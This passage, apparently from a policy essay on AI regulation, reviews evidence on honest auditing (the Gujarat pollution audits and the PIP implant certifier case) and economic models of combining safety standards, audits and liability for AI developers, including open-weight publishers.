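About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were polluting less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

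The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because they risked the most severe penalties. When the regulator found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the figure was below 10%. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them, but did not bring most offenders up to the standard. Cutting off utilities, the regulator's most severe penalty, also works on a plant with no money. About one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once in the year before the trial.

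Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They could not test its parts separately, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if no one re-checked the results, and auditors could still win business by being known as lenient if plants chose them.

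AI regulators could copy the central fund more easily than the re-checks. A college can re-check a chimney by measuring it again with the same equipment, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A disagreement would therefore be a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Random assignment would also be difficult because there are so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models, and many of their organisations specialise in one kind of danger. A regulator could still choose at random among the qualified organisations, perhaps appointing each for several years so that it could learn how a lab works.

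### Suing the auditor: the PIP breast implants

Another way to make auditors careful is to let victims sue them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and asked the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality controls and designs under European law. TÜV Rheinland first approved the quality controls in 1997. In 2002, PIP began filling implants with a cheap, unapproved industrial gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates. By then surgeons had put the implants into tens of thousands of women, and health authorities could only advise having them removed. Suspending the certificates did little for these women, just as failing an open-weight model in an audit does little once people have downloaded it.

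PIP went into liquidation the same month. It had insurance, but Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that a court capped the insurer's cover at €3 million. Shared among 10,000 women, that would be €300 each, and TÜV Rheinland could pay far more.

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, described a fairly simple case against the auditor. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. It had deleted its industrial gel purchases from its records but had not faked any purchases of the approved gel. Anyone who compared the purchases with the number of implants would have seen that something was wrong, and the auditors acknowledged they had checked the purchasing department. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

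TÜV Rheinland stresses in its defence, in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test implants, and that criminal courts had found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The European Union's highest court partly supported this view in 2017. It ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must investigate if there are signs that a product breaks the rules. The French courts decided that the missing gel was such a sign.

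The litigation over TÜV Rheinland's liability lasted at least ten years. A lower court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to return their damages. The Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland liable, and said it was the first appeal court to do so (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). Three months later, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), judges in Paris rejected the claims of women who had received their implants before September 2006. In 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but told a court in Lyon to reconsider the damages, because the appeal court had included implants made before the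 fraud began.

Some women received advance payments while they waited. The Spanish news agency EFE reported the first final awards in January 2026, nearly 16 years after the discovery. These awards covered 371 women and ranged from €6,000 to €47,000 each, with more rulings expected over the next two years.

Liability therefore gave victims someone to collect from after the manufacturer had failed, but it probably did less to make the auditors careful. In 2004, an auditor deciding whether to compare two sets of figures faced an award that might come two decades later, if at all, whereas a Gujarat auditor who invented a reading could be caught within weeks. A duty to investigate only when there are warning signs may reward auditors for not looking closely, although the French courts limited this problem by holding TÜV Rheinland responsible for missing a sign it should have noticed.

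Suing AI auditors would often produce less money. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and that of Apollo Research, another evaluator, at 15 to 20. Organisations that small could be judgment-proof themselves, and the threat of a huge claim might drive them out of auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Re-checks and the threat of losing accreditation would probably do more than lawsuits to keep small evaluators honest. Large accounting or certification firms, if they enter the market, would have more to lose in court.

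### Auditing without settled standards

The auditors in Gujarat had numerical limits to check, and TÜV Rheinland had the name of an approved gel, but AI auditors often have nothing so definite. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, use different scoring methods and often leave the conditions for passing unstated. A test that finds no danger also doesn't prove there is none. On this view, nobody yet knows how to do the audits that a law would require now.

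Governments and evaluators are still writing the standards. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk as the only generally recognized one. California passed laws in 2026 to develop standards for auditors and create a register of them. Evaluators formed an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, in December 2025, and it has issued an initial standard.

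Evaluators have shown that they can do useful work before the rules are finished. METR assessed four competing companies in early 2026 without an established template, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider METR's 2025 review of Anthropic one of the first audits to reach the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. A developer that lied as persistently as PIP might well deceive today's auditors.

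The lack of standards matters less when an auditor only has to check facts. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported all the results, and tested the same weights it plans to publish, without any agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The PIP fraud lasted more than seven years despite a clear standard because nobody checked facts of this sort. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is much harder, and a regulator that blocked a release on those grounds would be relying heavily on one evaluator's judgement. For a hosted model, the regulator can begin with the factual checks and revise its view of the risk as evidence comes in, but for an open-weight model it has to decide before release, when it has the least evidence.

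## When the two together beat either alone

A regulator usually has to apply one safety standard to developers whose models differ in how much harm they could do, and it often knows less than the developers do about those differences. Liability lets each developer fit its care to its own risk, but it has little effect on a developer that cannot pay or that victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell's 1983 model shows how using both can make up for the weaknesses of each. Later papers show that whether this works depends on how developers differ in their ability to pay, the harm they could do and their chance of being sued.

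### One standard for many different risks

Shavell models parties that differ only in the harm *h* an accident would cause. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how common each level of harm is, so it sets a single standard *s* that everyone must meet before operating. If the regulator relies on the standard alone, its best choice is the level of care that would be right for a party posing the average harm. Less dangerous parties then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little because they have no reason to exceed the standard.

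Under joint use, a party must meet the standard and also pay for any harm it does. Let *L(h)* be the care that liability alone would induce. The party's care is then

max(*s*, *L(h)*),

meaning whichever of the two is larger. The standard fixes the care of the less dangerous parties, while the more dangerous ones exceed it because they have more to lose in court.

A regulator that can count on lawsuits should therefore set a lower standard. Under regulation alone, lowering the standard makes every party less careful, including the most dangerous. Under joint use, parties that already exceed the standard carry on as before. Only the less dangerous ones cut back, and many of them were spending too much anyway. So the regulator should consider only the parties that the standard binds, and raise it until another dollar of care from them would prevent just one dollar of expected harm:

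−*p′(s)* × (average harm among the parties the standard binds) = 1.

Under regulation alone, the average would cover all parties and so would be higher.

In this model, joint use is best only when liability falls between two extremes. If victims are certain to sue and every party can pay in full, liability alone produces the right care, so a standard cannot improve on it. If liability is so weak that no party would exceed the best standard, adding it to that standard changes nothing. Shavell assumes strict liability but expects broadly the same results under negligence.

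### Shavell's three cases

In his numerical example, spending *x* dollars on care leaves an accident probability of exp(−0.1*x*), so each extra $10 cuts the risk by about 63%. Harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The right amount of care runs from about $69 for the least dangerous party to $92 for the most dangerous. The best standard under regulation alone is $86.12, which is right for a party that could do $55,000 of harm.

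Shavell then varies the parties' assets and the chance that victims sue. The standards below are his. The last three columns follow from his formulas and show average social cost (care plus expected harm).

| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Best standard under joint use | Cost with liability alone | Cost with a standard alone | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | $94.73 | $96.12 | $94.73 |
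| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | $96.17 | $96.12 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | $99.44 | $96.12 | $96.12 |

With $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the standard affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 and a 65% chance, it affects those that could do less than about $31,000. With $60,000 and a 50% chance, it binds everyone, and liability adds nothing.

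Combining the tools saves only about a tenth of a cent per party in the first row and 8 cents in the second. Shavell ranks liability alone above the standard alone in the second row, although by his formulas the standard is 5 cents better. The differences are small because all these parties could pay for at least 60% of the largest harm and have at least an even chance of being sued. Many open-weight publishers are much further from full liability.

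The regulator may also know something the parties do not. In an extension of the model, part of the harm depends on a danger common to all parties, which only the regulator can measure. The parties expect this danger to add $10,000 to the harm, but the true figure may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard under joint use is $70 if the true figure is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is $0, there should be no standard, because the parties overestimate the danger and are already too careful.

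This gives a regulator with specialists in biological weapons a reason to set stricter standards than developers think necessary. But this reason applies only where the regulator knows more than the developers. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that society relies heavily on the leading AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. He considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers investigate those risks properly.

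### Schmitz's objection

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argues that Shavell's case for joint use depends on some victims not suing, which courts could correct for by raising damages. If only half of victims sue, a court could award double damages to those who do. More generally, it could award *h/q*, the harm divided by the chance of a lawsuit. A party that can afford these damages then expects to lose *h* in an accident, so it takes the right amount of care.

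With damages set in this way, Schmitz proves that using both tools never helps if everyone is equally rich. Suppose each party has assets *y*. Parties whose potential harm is at most *qy* can pay the increased damages, so they take the right amount of care. More dangerous parties all take only the care that would be right for a harm of *qy*. A standard at or below that level binds only parties who already take the right amount of care, so it can only make them take too much. A higher standard binds everyone, which makes liability redundant. The government should therefore use only the standard if assets are below some threshold, and only liability if they are above it. The threshold is always lower than average harm divided by *q*.

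In Shavell's case, where parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, dividing damages by 0.9 would lead every party that could do up to $72,000 of harm to take the right amount of care, which would leave nothing for the $70 standard to correct.

The objection is convincing for rich developers, at least in principle. If victims of an open-weight model had a one-in-eight chance of suing successfully, a court could award $80 million for a $10 million harm, and a company like Meta could pay. But a firm with $20 million could not. Courts also usually award only enough to compensate for the harm done. To award more, a court would have to estimate how many similar victims never sued, which is hard when most don't know an AI model was involved.

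The chance of a lawsuit also differs between developers, so a single multiplier would not suit them all. Rouillon (2008), in *Safety regulation vs. liability with heterogeneous probabilities of suit*, finds that using both tools is then always optimal, with each less strict than it would be alone. In a companion paper, *Variable Probabilities of Suit and Liability Rules* (2008), he shows that a negligence rule avoids this difficulty. If damages are large enough, every party will take the care the court requires, whatever its chance of being sued. This again works only if developers can pay large damages.

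Schmitz reaches a different answer when wealth varies. In his model, poor parties have assets below the threshold, so regulation would be best if everyone were like them. Rich parties have assets greater than average harm divided by *q*. If the share of poor parties is large enough, using both tools beats using either alone. The standard makes the poor take care, and liability makes the more dangerous rich parties take more care than the standard requires. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than under regulation alone.

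He points out that the government could do better still by applying the standard only to the poor and leaving the rich to liability. The poor would face the full standard that is best under regulation alone. He adds that one could argue that such a rule denies people equal protection of the law.

### An illustration with rich and poor developers

The numbers below are invented, but the formula for the risk, exp(−0.1*x*), is Shavell's. Each developer knows whether its model could do $10,000 or $100,000 of harm, and the two are equally common. Half the developers can pay for the full harm. The other half expect to pay at most $1,000 after an accident. They might have $1,000 and be certain to be sued, or have $8,000 and a one-in-eight chance of being sued. The middle columns show how much each developer spends on care.

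| Policy | Poor, $10,000 harm | Poor, $100,000 harm | Rich, $10,000 harm | Rich, $100,000 harm | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $46.05 | $46.05 | $69.08 | $92.10 | $343.3 |
| Standard of $86.12 alone | $86.12 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 |
| Liability and a standard of $82.94 for all | $82.94 | $82.94 | $82.94 | $92.10 | $95.23 |
| Standard of $86.12 for the poor, liability for the rich | $86.12 | $86.12 | $69.08 | $92.10 | $93.36 |
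| Liability for all, standard of $82.94 for the rich only | $46.05 | $46.05 | $82.94 | $92.10 | $344.9 |

Under liability alone, rich developers take the right amount of care, but poor developers spend $46.05 on care however much harm they could do. This leaves each poor developer with a 1% chance of an accident, which means $1,000 of expected harm for the more dangerous ones. Adding a standard greatly improves the outcome because it makes these developers take more care.

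Adding liability to the standard saves only another 89 cents. Liability leads the most dangerous rich developers to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator can set the standard for the other three groups. Their average harm is $40,000, and the right amount to spend on care for that harm is $82.94.

The illustration easily meets Schmitz's conditions. Half the developers in it are poor, but a standard would beat liability alone even if just over 1% were, because each careless poor developer is so costly.

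Applying the standard only to poor developers is best because it leaves the less dangerous rich developers free to spend $69.08, the right amount for them. Applying it only to rich developers is worse than having no standard, because it makes the less dangerous ones spend about $14 too much and does nothing about poor developers. Laws that exempt small firms regulate in this way, so they need a justification that the illustration leaves out.

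### Whether small developers can do as much harm

Exempting small developers may be justified if they do less harm. Schmitz assumes that a party's wealth doesn't affect how much harm it might cause, and the illustration is based on the same assumption. Suppose instead that the poor developers' models could do only $100 or $1,000 of harm. These developers could then pay in full, so liability would make them take the right care, which is $23.03 or $46.05 respectively. A standard of $82.94 would almost double their average social cost, from about $45 to $83, so the law would be right to exempt them.

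In this version, potential harm and ability to pay are both a hundred times smaller for poor developers than for rich ones. If harm falls only tenfold, to $1,000 or $10,000, liability alone is no longer enough. Poor developers still spend $46.05, and their average social cost is $101. The best standard for them, $63.10, would reduce that cost to $73. Whether to audit small developers therefore depends on whether potential harm falls as fast as ability to pay as developers get smaller.

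In the chemical industry, smaller companies probably do somewhat less harm, since a small plant stores fewer chemicals than a large one. The link between size and harm is weaker in AI. A publisher with almost no money can fine-tune a powerful model that a rich company released and post the result for anyone to download, so a model made by a few people can still have many users.

On the other hand, most of the millions of models online are not dangerous, and a small publisher usually can't afford to train the most capable ones from scratch. Releasing a model may also add little harm if criminals can already get an equally useful one elsewhere. Potential harm therefore varies widely among small publishers. A rule based on what a model can do would reflect those differences better than one based on the publisher's revenue, although someone would first have to test the model, at least briefly.

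### Adding the cost of audits

The analysis so far assumes that checking compliance with the standard costs nothing. Shavell left administrative costs out of his formal model, but he offers a rough comparison. If handling an accident through the legal system costs about $200, because most disputes settle cheaply, and the chance of an accident is 0.0003, liability costs an average of 6 cents per party (Shavell's paper prints 18 cents). Checking every party would almost certainly cost more, though he notes that checking only some at random could save a lot.

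An AI audit can easily cost more than the care it checks. If the illustration's figures are in thousands of dollars, models can do $10 million or $100 million of harm, and poor developers expect to pay at most $1 million. If an audit costs $200,000, as in the earlier example of a small publisher, auditing everyone and keeping liability now costs an average of $295,000 per developer, compared with $343,000 under liability alone. Auditing only poor developers lowers the average to $193,000.

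With audits at this price, exempting small developers makes sense more often. If their potential harms are a tenth of large developers', the standard saves only about $28,000 per small developer, far less than the audit costs. It is then better to exempt them, even though they take too little care under liability alone. In this example, auditing small developers is worthwhile only if their potential harms are at least 44% of large developers'.

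The cost depends on what the auditor does. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels ranging from audits over a limited period, which may be enough for a small publisher's finished weights, to continuous verification, which a large lab's changing systems may need. Random audits backed by fines would cost less, but the fines would do little to deter a publisher with no money.

### Why a rich lab may still need an audit

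The illustration recommends relying on liability alone for rich developers, on the assumption that they can pay for any harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this assumption does not hold for large catastrophes.

Suppose the more dangerous rich developers in the original illustration could do $10 million of harm instead of $100,000, but could still pay only $100,000. They would still spend $92.10, and the average social cost of rich developers would rise from about $91 to $586. A standard of $131.23 would reduce this to $141. The argument for auditing small developers then applies to the large lab too.

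Another reason to use both tools is that auditors cannot see all the care a developer takes. Bhole and Wagner (2008), in *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, study firms that can take both observable and unobservable care and may not have to pay damages. A standard can require only observable care, whereas liability gives firms a reason to take both kinds. They find that using the two together can raise welfare even if every firm is able to pay damages. This holds even if courts can multiply damages, as long as a firm's expected liability payments count as a social cost.

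An auditor can verify that a lab ran a set of tests before releasing a model. It is much harder to verify that the staff who monitor the model are alert, or that managers don't press them to ignore warnings. Reinshagen, in a thesis chapter on regulation and liability, gives similar examples from hazardous industries. The argument for adding liability to audits is weaker for a small open-weight publisher, because it takes most of its precautions before release and they leave evidence that an auditor can examine.

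Reinshagen also shows that a standard used alongside liability should not always be lower than ideal care. If observable and unobservable care prevent accidents independently, the regulator should require the ideal amount of observable care. If each makes the other more useful, a stricter standard encourages firms to take more unobservable care. But firms still take too little of it, which makes observable care less useful. When unobservable care falls far enough short, this second effect is larger and the standard should be below the ideal. A regulator would need to know which of these situations it faced before following Shavell's advice to set a lower standard.

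### When nobody knows what a court will require

The models so far mostly assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer may not know in advance how much care a court will require. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue from this uncertainty that regulation and liability should be used together. They leave aside bankruptcy and victims who don't sue.

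Let *R(x)* be the chance that a court would find care of *x* inadequate. In the notation used above, the firm minimises

*x + R(x)p(x)h*.

An extra dollar of care reduces the expected harm, but the firm values this reduction only to the extent that it expects to be found negligent. The dollar also reduces the chance of that finding, which benefits the firm but not society. If the firm has only a vague idea of what the court will require, a little more care barely changes its chance of being found negligent, so it spends too little. If it has a fairly good idea, it may spend too much to avoid liability. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology whose legal standard is very uncertain. AI is probably similar, since courts have decided so few relevant cases.

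They find that a required standard always makes firms take more care, so it helps if firms were taking too little and does harm if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, the best standard is below the ideal level of care, because fear of liability makes firms exceed it.

The mechanism depends on what the standard leads firms to believe. In the earlier example, a release could do $10 million of harm, and $300,000 of testing cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that a court would require no testing and a 25% chance that it would require the full $300,000. Without the tests, the developer expects to pay $250,000 in damages, which is less than the tests cost, so it skips them. Now suppose the law requires a $50,000 test that reduces the risk to 9%.

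Kolstad and colleagues assume that the firm rules out any court standard below the legal minimum and raises the probability of the remaining ones proportionally. The developer would then be certain that the court will require $300,000 of testing. Stopping at the $50,000 test would cost it $950,000, including expected damages, so it does all the testing. But it might conclude that the required test would probably satisfy a court. If it puts the chance of that at 75%, stopping there would cost $275,000, including expected damages, so it does no more. A low legal minimum can therefore lead developers to test more or to do only what is required, depending on how they expect courts to treat it.

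Schmitz criticises the model because its regulator could simply require the ideal level of care. Regulation alone would then solve the problem, and the model gives no reason to use liability as well. This is a serious weakness in an argument for creating both tools from scratch. It matters less when a legislature is deciding whether to add audits to existing negligence law, because the legislature still needs to know how the two will interact.

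The original paper's mathematics also had a gap. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, noted that the paper used average damages to calculate what a negligent firm would pay. But a court might demand more care in the cases where the harm was greatest, so damages in the cases a firm loses could be higher than average. They closed the gap by assuming that courts award the damages expected before the accident, and that the chance of an accident does not depend on the circumstances that shape the court's view.

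Even if everyone knows what the court will require, a low regulatory standard can have a large effect under negligence. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, observe that a developer unable to pay for the harm it could do may still save only a little by taking less care than the court requires. Using Shavell's formula, take a developer with $3,000 whose model could do $10,000 of harm. Satisfying the court costs $69.08. Without regulation, the developer would rather spend $57.04 and risk an expected $10 in damages, which saves it about $2. If a regulator requires $65 of care, doing only that much costs $69.51 including expected damages, so it becomes cheaper to spend $69.08 and owe nothing.

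The standard therefore produces the ideal care even though it requires less. This works best on developers almost rich enough to be deterred by negligence alone. A developer with $1,000 would stop at $65, and the regulator would have to require about $68 to get the same result. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that the method does not work under strict liability if care affects only the probability of harm, because taking full care then gives the developer no immunity.

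### Developers that leave

All these models keep the number of developers fixed. Schmitz explicitly assumes that each party gains enough from its activity to continue it whatever the rules are. This is the least realistic assumption for a small publisher that earns nothing from its AI model.

If the illustration's figures are in thousands of dollars, a poor developer facing liability alone expects to spend about $56,000 on care and damages. Meeting the $86,120 standard and paying for a $200,000 audit would raise its costs to about $286,000. If it values its release at $100,000, it would go ahead under liability alone but not under the audit rule.

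Whether driving the developer away is a loss depends on what the release is worth to everyone. The average poor developer's release costs society $596,000 in care and expected harm without a standard, and $296,000 with the standard and the audit. If the release is worth $400,000 in total, society loses $196,000 when it goes ahead unaudited, so it is better off if the developer leaves. Society would gain $104,000 if the developer stayed and had the audit, but somebody else would have to pay for part of it. If the release is worth $1 million, society gains from it even without an audit, and the audit rule eliminates that gain by driving the developer away.

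Costs can also affect how careful a developer is if it stays. In Shavell's model, more liability never reduces care. In Tsoy's model of a provider selling AI to other firms, making the provider liable gives it more reason to prevent accidents but also reduces the profits of everyone involved, which limits what they can invest in safety. Which effect is larger depends on how accident costs change with investment. In one version of the model, the provider recovers its liability costs through higher fees, and nobody becomes more careful.

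## Economic models of testing and liability built for AI

Most of the models discussed so far assume that a developer knows how much harm its product could do. The developer and regulator of a new AI system may not know this until people have used it. Economists have therefore begun to build models in which a trial can reveal some of the danger before a full release. These models' conclusions about liability depend heavily on how much the trial reveals and on whether the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

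### A developer that shares society's beliefs

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a single developer that sells an AI system to identical households. The developer first decides how novel to make the system. A more novel system is more useful, but its harm is more uncertain. In the first of two periods, the developer either sells to everyone or tries the system on a small group (beta testing). Even a tiny trial reveals the harm exactly. In the second period, the developer sells to everyone or withdraws the system. A trial costs only the sales the developer gives up in the first period.

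The developer suffers as much harm as any one household but ignores the harm to everyone else. Let *u* be the benefit to users, *H* the harm to each household and *N* the number of households, with *u* and *H* on the same scale. After a trial, an unregulated developer sells whenever *H* is at most *u*. Society gains only if *H* is at most *u*/(*N* + 1), where the added 1 counts the developer. If the developer must pay for all the harm to others, it makes the right choices about novelty, testing and release.

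Guerreiro and colleagues then cap the developer's payments at its revenue in each period. In an invented example, users would pay $50 million for a system that has a 20% chance of doing $400 million of harm and otherwise does none. The expected harm is $80 million, so society would lose from an immediate release. But the developer can lose only its revenue, so it expects to pay $10 million and goes ahead. If a trial first showed that the harm would be $400 million, the developer would have nothing to gain from selling, because it would have to hand over all its revenue.

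Capped liability is therefore enough to prevent a harmful release once everyone knows the harm, but it does not make the developer run the trial. If the regulator requires a trial, that requirement and capped liability together produce the best outcome whenever a trial is worthwhile, without the developer needing permission to release. When immediate release would have been better, society loses only the benefits of the first period, which is a small loss if the trial is short.

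Regulatory approval without liability doesn't work as well in this version. Suppose a cautious design would earn $40 million and do no harm, while a more novel one would earn $60 million and do $30 million of harm. The regulator would approve the novel design after a trial because its benefits exceed its harm. The developer would choose it because it earns $20 million more, even though society would gain $10 million more from the cautious one. Liability would reduce the developer's profit on the novel design to $30 million, so the developer would choose the cautious one.

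The result for capped liability depends on the developer having revenue to lose. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue, so it would owe nothing under this cap. Even if a trial revealed $400 million of harm, the developer would have no financial reason to withhold the model.

### A developer that is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues kept these conclusions in a January 2024 revision but had replaced them by March 2025. In the latest version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that approval can achieve the best outcome without liability.

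The developer now starts with a finished system and chooses only how many people may use it in each period. It may be more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm, and the regulator cannot observe its beliefs. The paper cites disagreement among leading researchers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has dismissed such concerns as overblown.

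Liability still works if the developer shares society's beliefs and can pay in full, but it fails for a more optimistic developer, even a rich one. Suppose the developer of the $50 million system thinks the chance of $400 million in harm is 5%, not 20%. It expects to pay $20 million in damages and make a profit of $30 million, so it releases the system, even though the regulator expects society to lose $30 million. Shavell had already noted that parties who underestimate a risk take too little care. The new difficulty is that a regulator cannot correct the error by raising damages unless it knows how optimistic each developer is.

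A tax set before release, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, would avoid part of this problem. But the developer would still overestimate the chance of a good result from the trial, and so test on too many people. In the model, a larger trial is more likely to reveal something useful but exposes more people to harm. Suppose there are a million potential users, and a trial with *n* of them has a √(*n*/10,000) chance of producing information. For each participant, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit by $100. The regulator estimates a 10% chance that the information would justify a full release, which would then be worth $10 per user. The best trial has 2,500 participants, which gives it a 50% chance of producing information and an expected net benefit of $250,000.

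A developer that puts the chance of a favourable result at 20% would choose 10,000 participants, even with the tax. The regulator estimates that the cost of this larger trial would cancel out its benefit. A tax could correct this too, but only if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' solution, the regulator limits the first release to the right number of people, then approves or forbids a full release based on the trial's results. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each wants to release to at least as many people as the limit allows, so they all release to exactly that number.

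The case for approval is weaker than this result may suggest, because the paper measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. The same policy blocks useful systems if the developer is right about the risk, and allows harmful ones if both underestimate it. A developer might also know that its system is more dangerous than the regulator thinks. Liability would give that developer a reason to hold the system back, but approval alone would not.

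### Why the conclusion changed

Three assumptions account for most of the difference between the versions.

| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's choices | Novelty, trial and release | Trial and release only |
| Developer's beliefs | Same as society's | Possibly more optimistic, and private |
| What a trial reveals | The exact harm | Some of the harm, if anything |
| Full liability | Works | Fails if the developer is more optimistic |
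| Liability capped at revenue | Works if testing is mandatory and worthwhile | Fails even with shared beliefs |
| Approval without liability | Fails | Works |

Approval became sufficient because the developer no longer chooses the design, so it cannot pick an overly risky one that is just good enough to pass, as in the example with the $60 million system. Full liability stopped working because of the difference in beliefs.

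Capped liability also fails for another reason, shown in the 2026 paper's appendix on limited liability. The appendix assumes that everyone has the same beliefs and that a trial no longer removes all doubt. Suppose that after a trial of the $50 million system there is still a 15% chance of $400 million in harm. The expected harm is $60 million, so the system should not go on sale. Under the cap, the developer expects to pay only $7.5 million and sells it anyway. Approval still works in this case. A tax based on expected harm would stop the release by taking all of the developer's revenue, but it would still lead to trials that are too large.

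The 2026 model also does not let developers spend money to make their systems safer, so liability can encourage only restraint in testing and release. The paper therefore does not show that liability is useless once a regulator can block releases. In practice, developers choose designs and take precautions that regulators cannot see, and liability can influence both. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages. They favour testing and approval when beliefs differ widely or when harm is hard to measure or trace.

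### Audits and the power to approve

In these models, everyone sees the result of the trial and can trust it. A real developer might choose undemanding testers or leave out bad results, so an independent auditor would have to check its testing and reporting. Under the 2023 policy, the developer then decides whether to release the system, knowing that it may have to pay for harm, while under the 2026 policy the regulator decides. With neither liability nor approval, a developer would have little reason to act on bad results.

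Developers may also have little reason to look for harms in their own products. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms. More investigation makes the firm more likely to discover a danger but less likely to complete the product. The regulator can investigate, fine the firm or ban the product, but only after the product is on the market.

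Figueroa and colleagues find that the rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions also remove the firm's motive to investigate whether its product is harmful. If the regulator allows products whose danger is unknown, evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the regulator bans such products, evidence might get the product approved, but the fine then takes all the profit. Weakening the fine or allowing a ban without proof can restore the motive, but the regulator then makes worse decisions. Requiring an audit before release might avoid this tradeoff, because the firm would have to investigate whether or not it expected to benefit. The model excludes this option by assuming that the regulator always arrives too late to require such an audit.

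Firms may also check too little because others share the benefits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a firm bears the whole cost of its checks, while other firms can use the resulting tools and safety knowledge. The paper says strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit-trail requirements all serve to make firms bear risks they would otherwise pass on to others. The three differ for a publisher with no money, because strict liability would barely affect it.

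### When nobody can reverse a release

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after a bad trial, but not published weights. The 2023 paper begins with the case where release is irreversible and testing beforehand is impossible. Either a limit on novelty or full liability is then enough to achieve the best outcome, but capped liability isn't. In the 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The regulator should then allow a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, based on what the regulator knows at the start, so it would forbid the $50 million system.

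This is too simple for open weights, because a developer can often host a model before publishing it. If a hosted trial revealed the harm of the $50 million system exactly, there would be an 80% chance of a release worth $50 million, so the trial would be worth up to $40 million. Waiting also has some value even if the first estimate looks slightly favourable, because a regulator can reverse a refusal later but a release is permanent.

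A large lab can easily run a hosted trial. A small publisher may not be able to afford the computers, in which case someone else would have to host the model or the regulator would have to decide without a trial. Even a good trial would miss some of the danger unless it included the tampering tests that auditors of open-weight models need. The publisher also couldn't give the weights to 2,500 trial participants and be confident that nobody else would get a copy.

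### Early access for defenders

Some AI systems can help both sides in a conflict. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. The policymaker chooses how long the bank can use the AI model before the attacker gets it, and how much liability there is for harm from a breach. Early access gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

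Gans finds that partial liability can be best even when the bank has early access. If greater liability makes the bank repair flaws faster, the attacker hurries to find one before it is repaired. Suppose full liability would lead the bank to spend an extra $10 million, which would prevent $15 million of expected harm if the attacker did not react. If the attacker's faster search reduces this benefit to $6 million, the extra spending makes society worse off.

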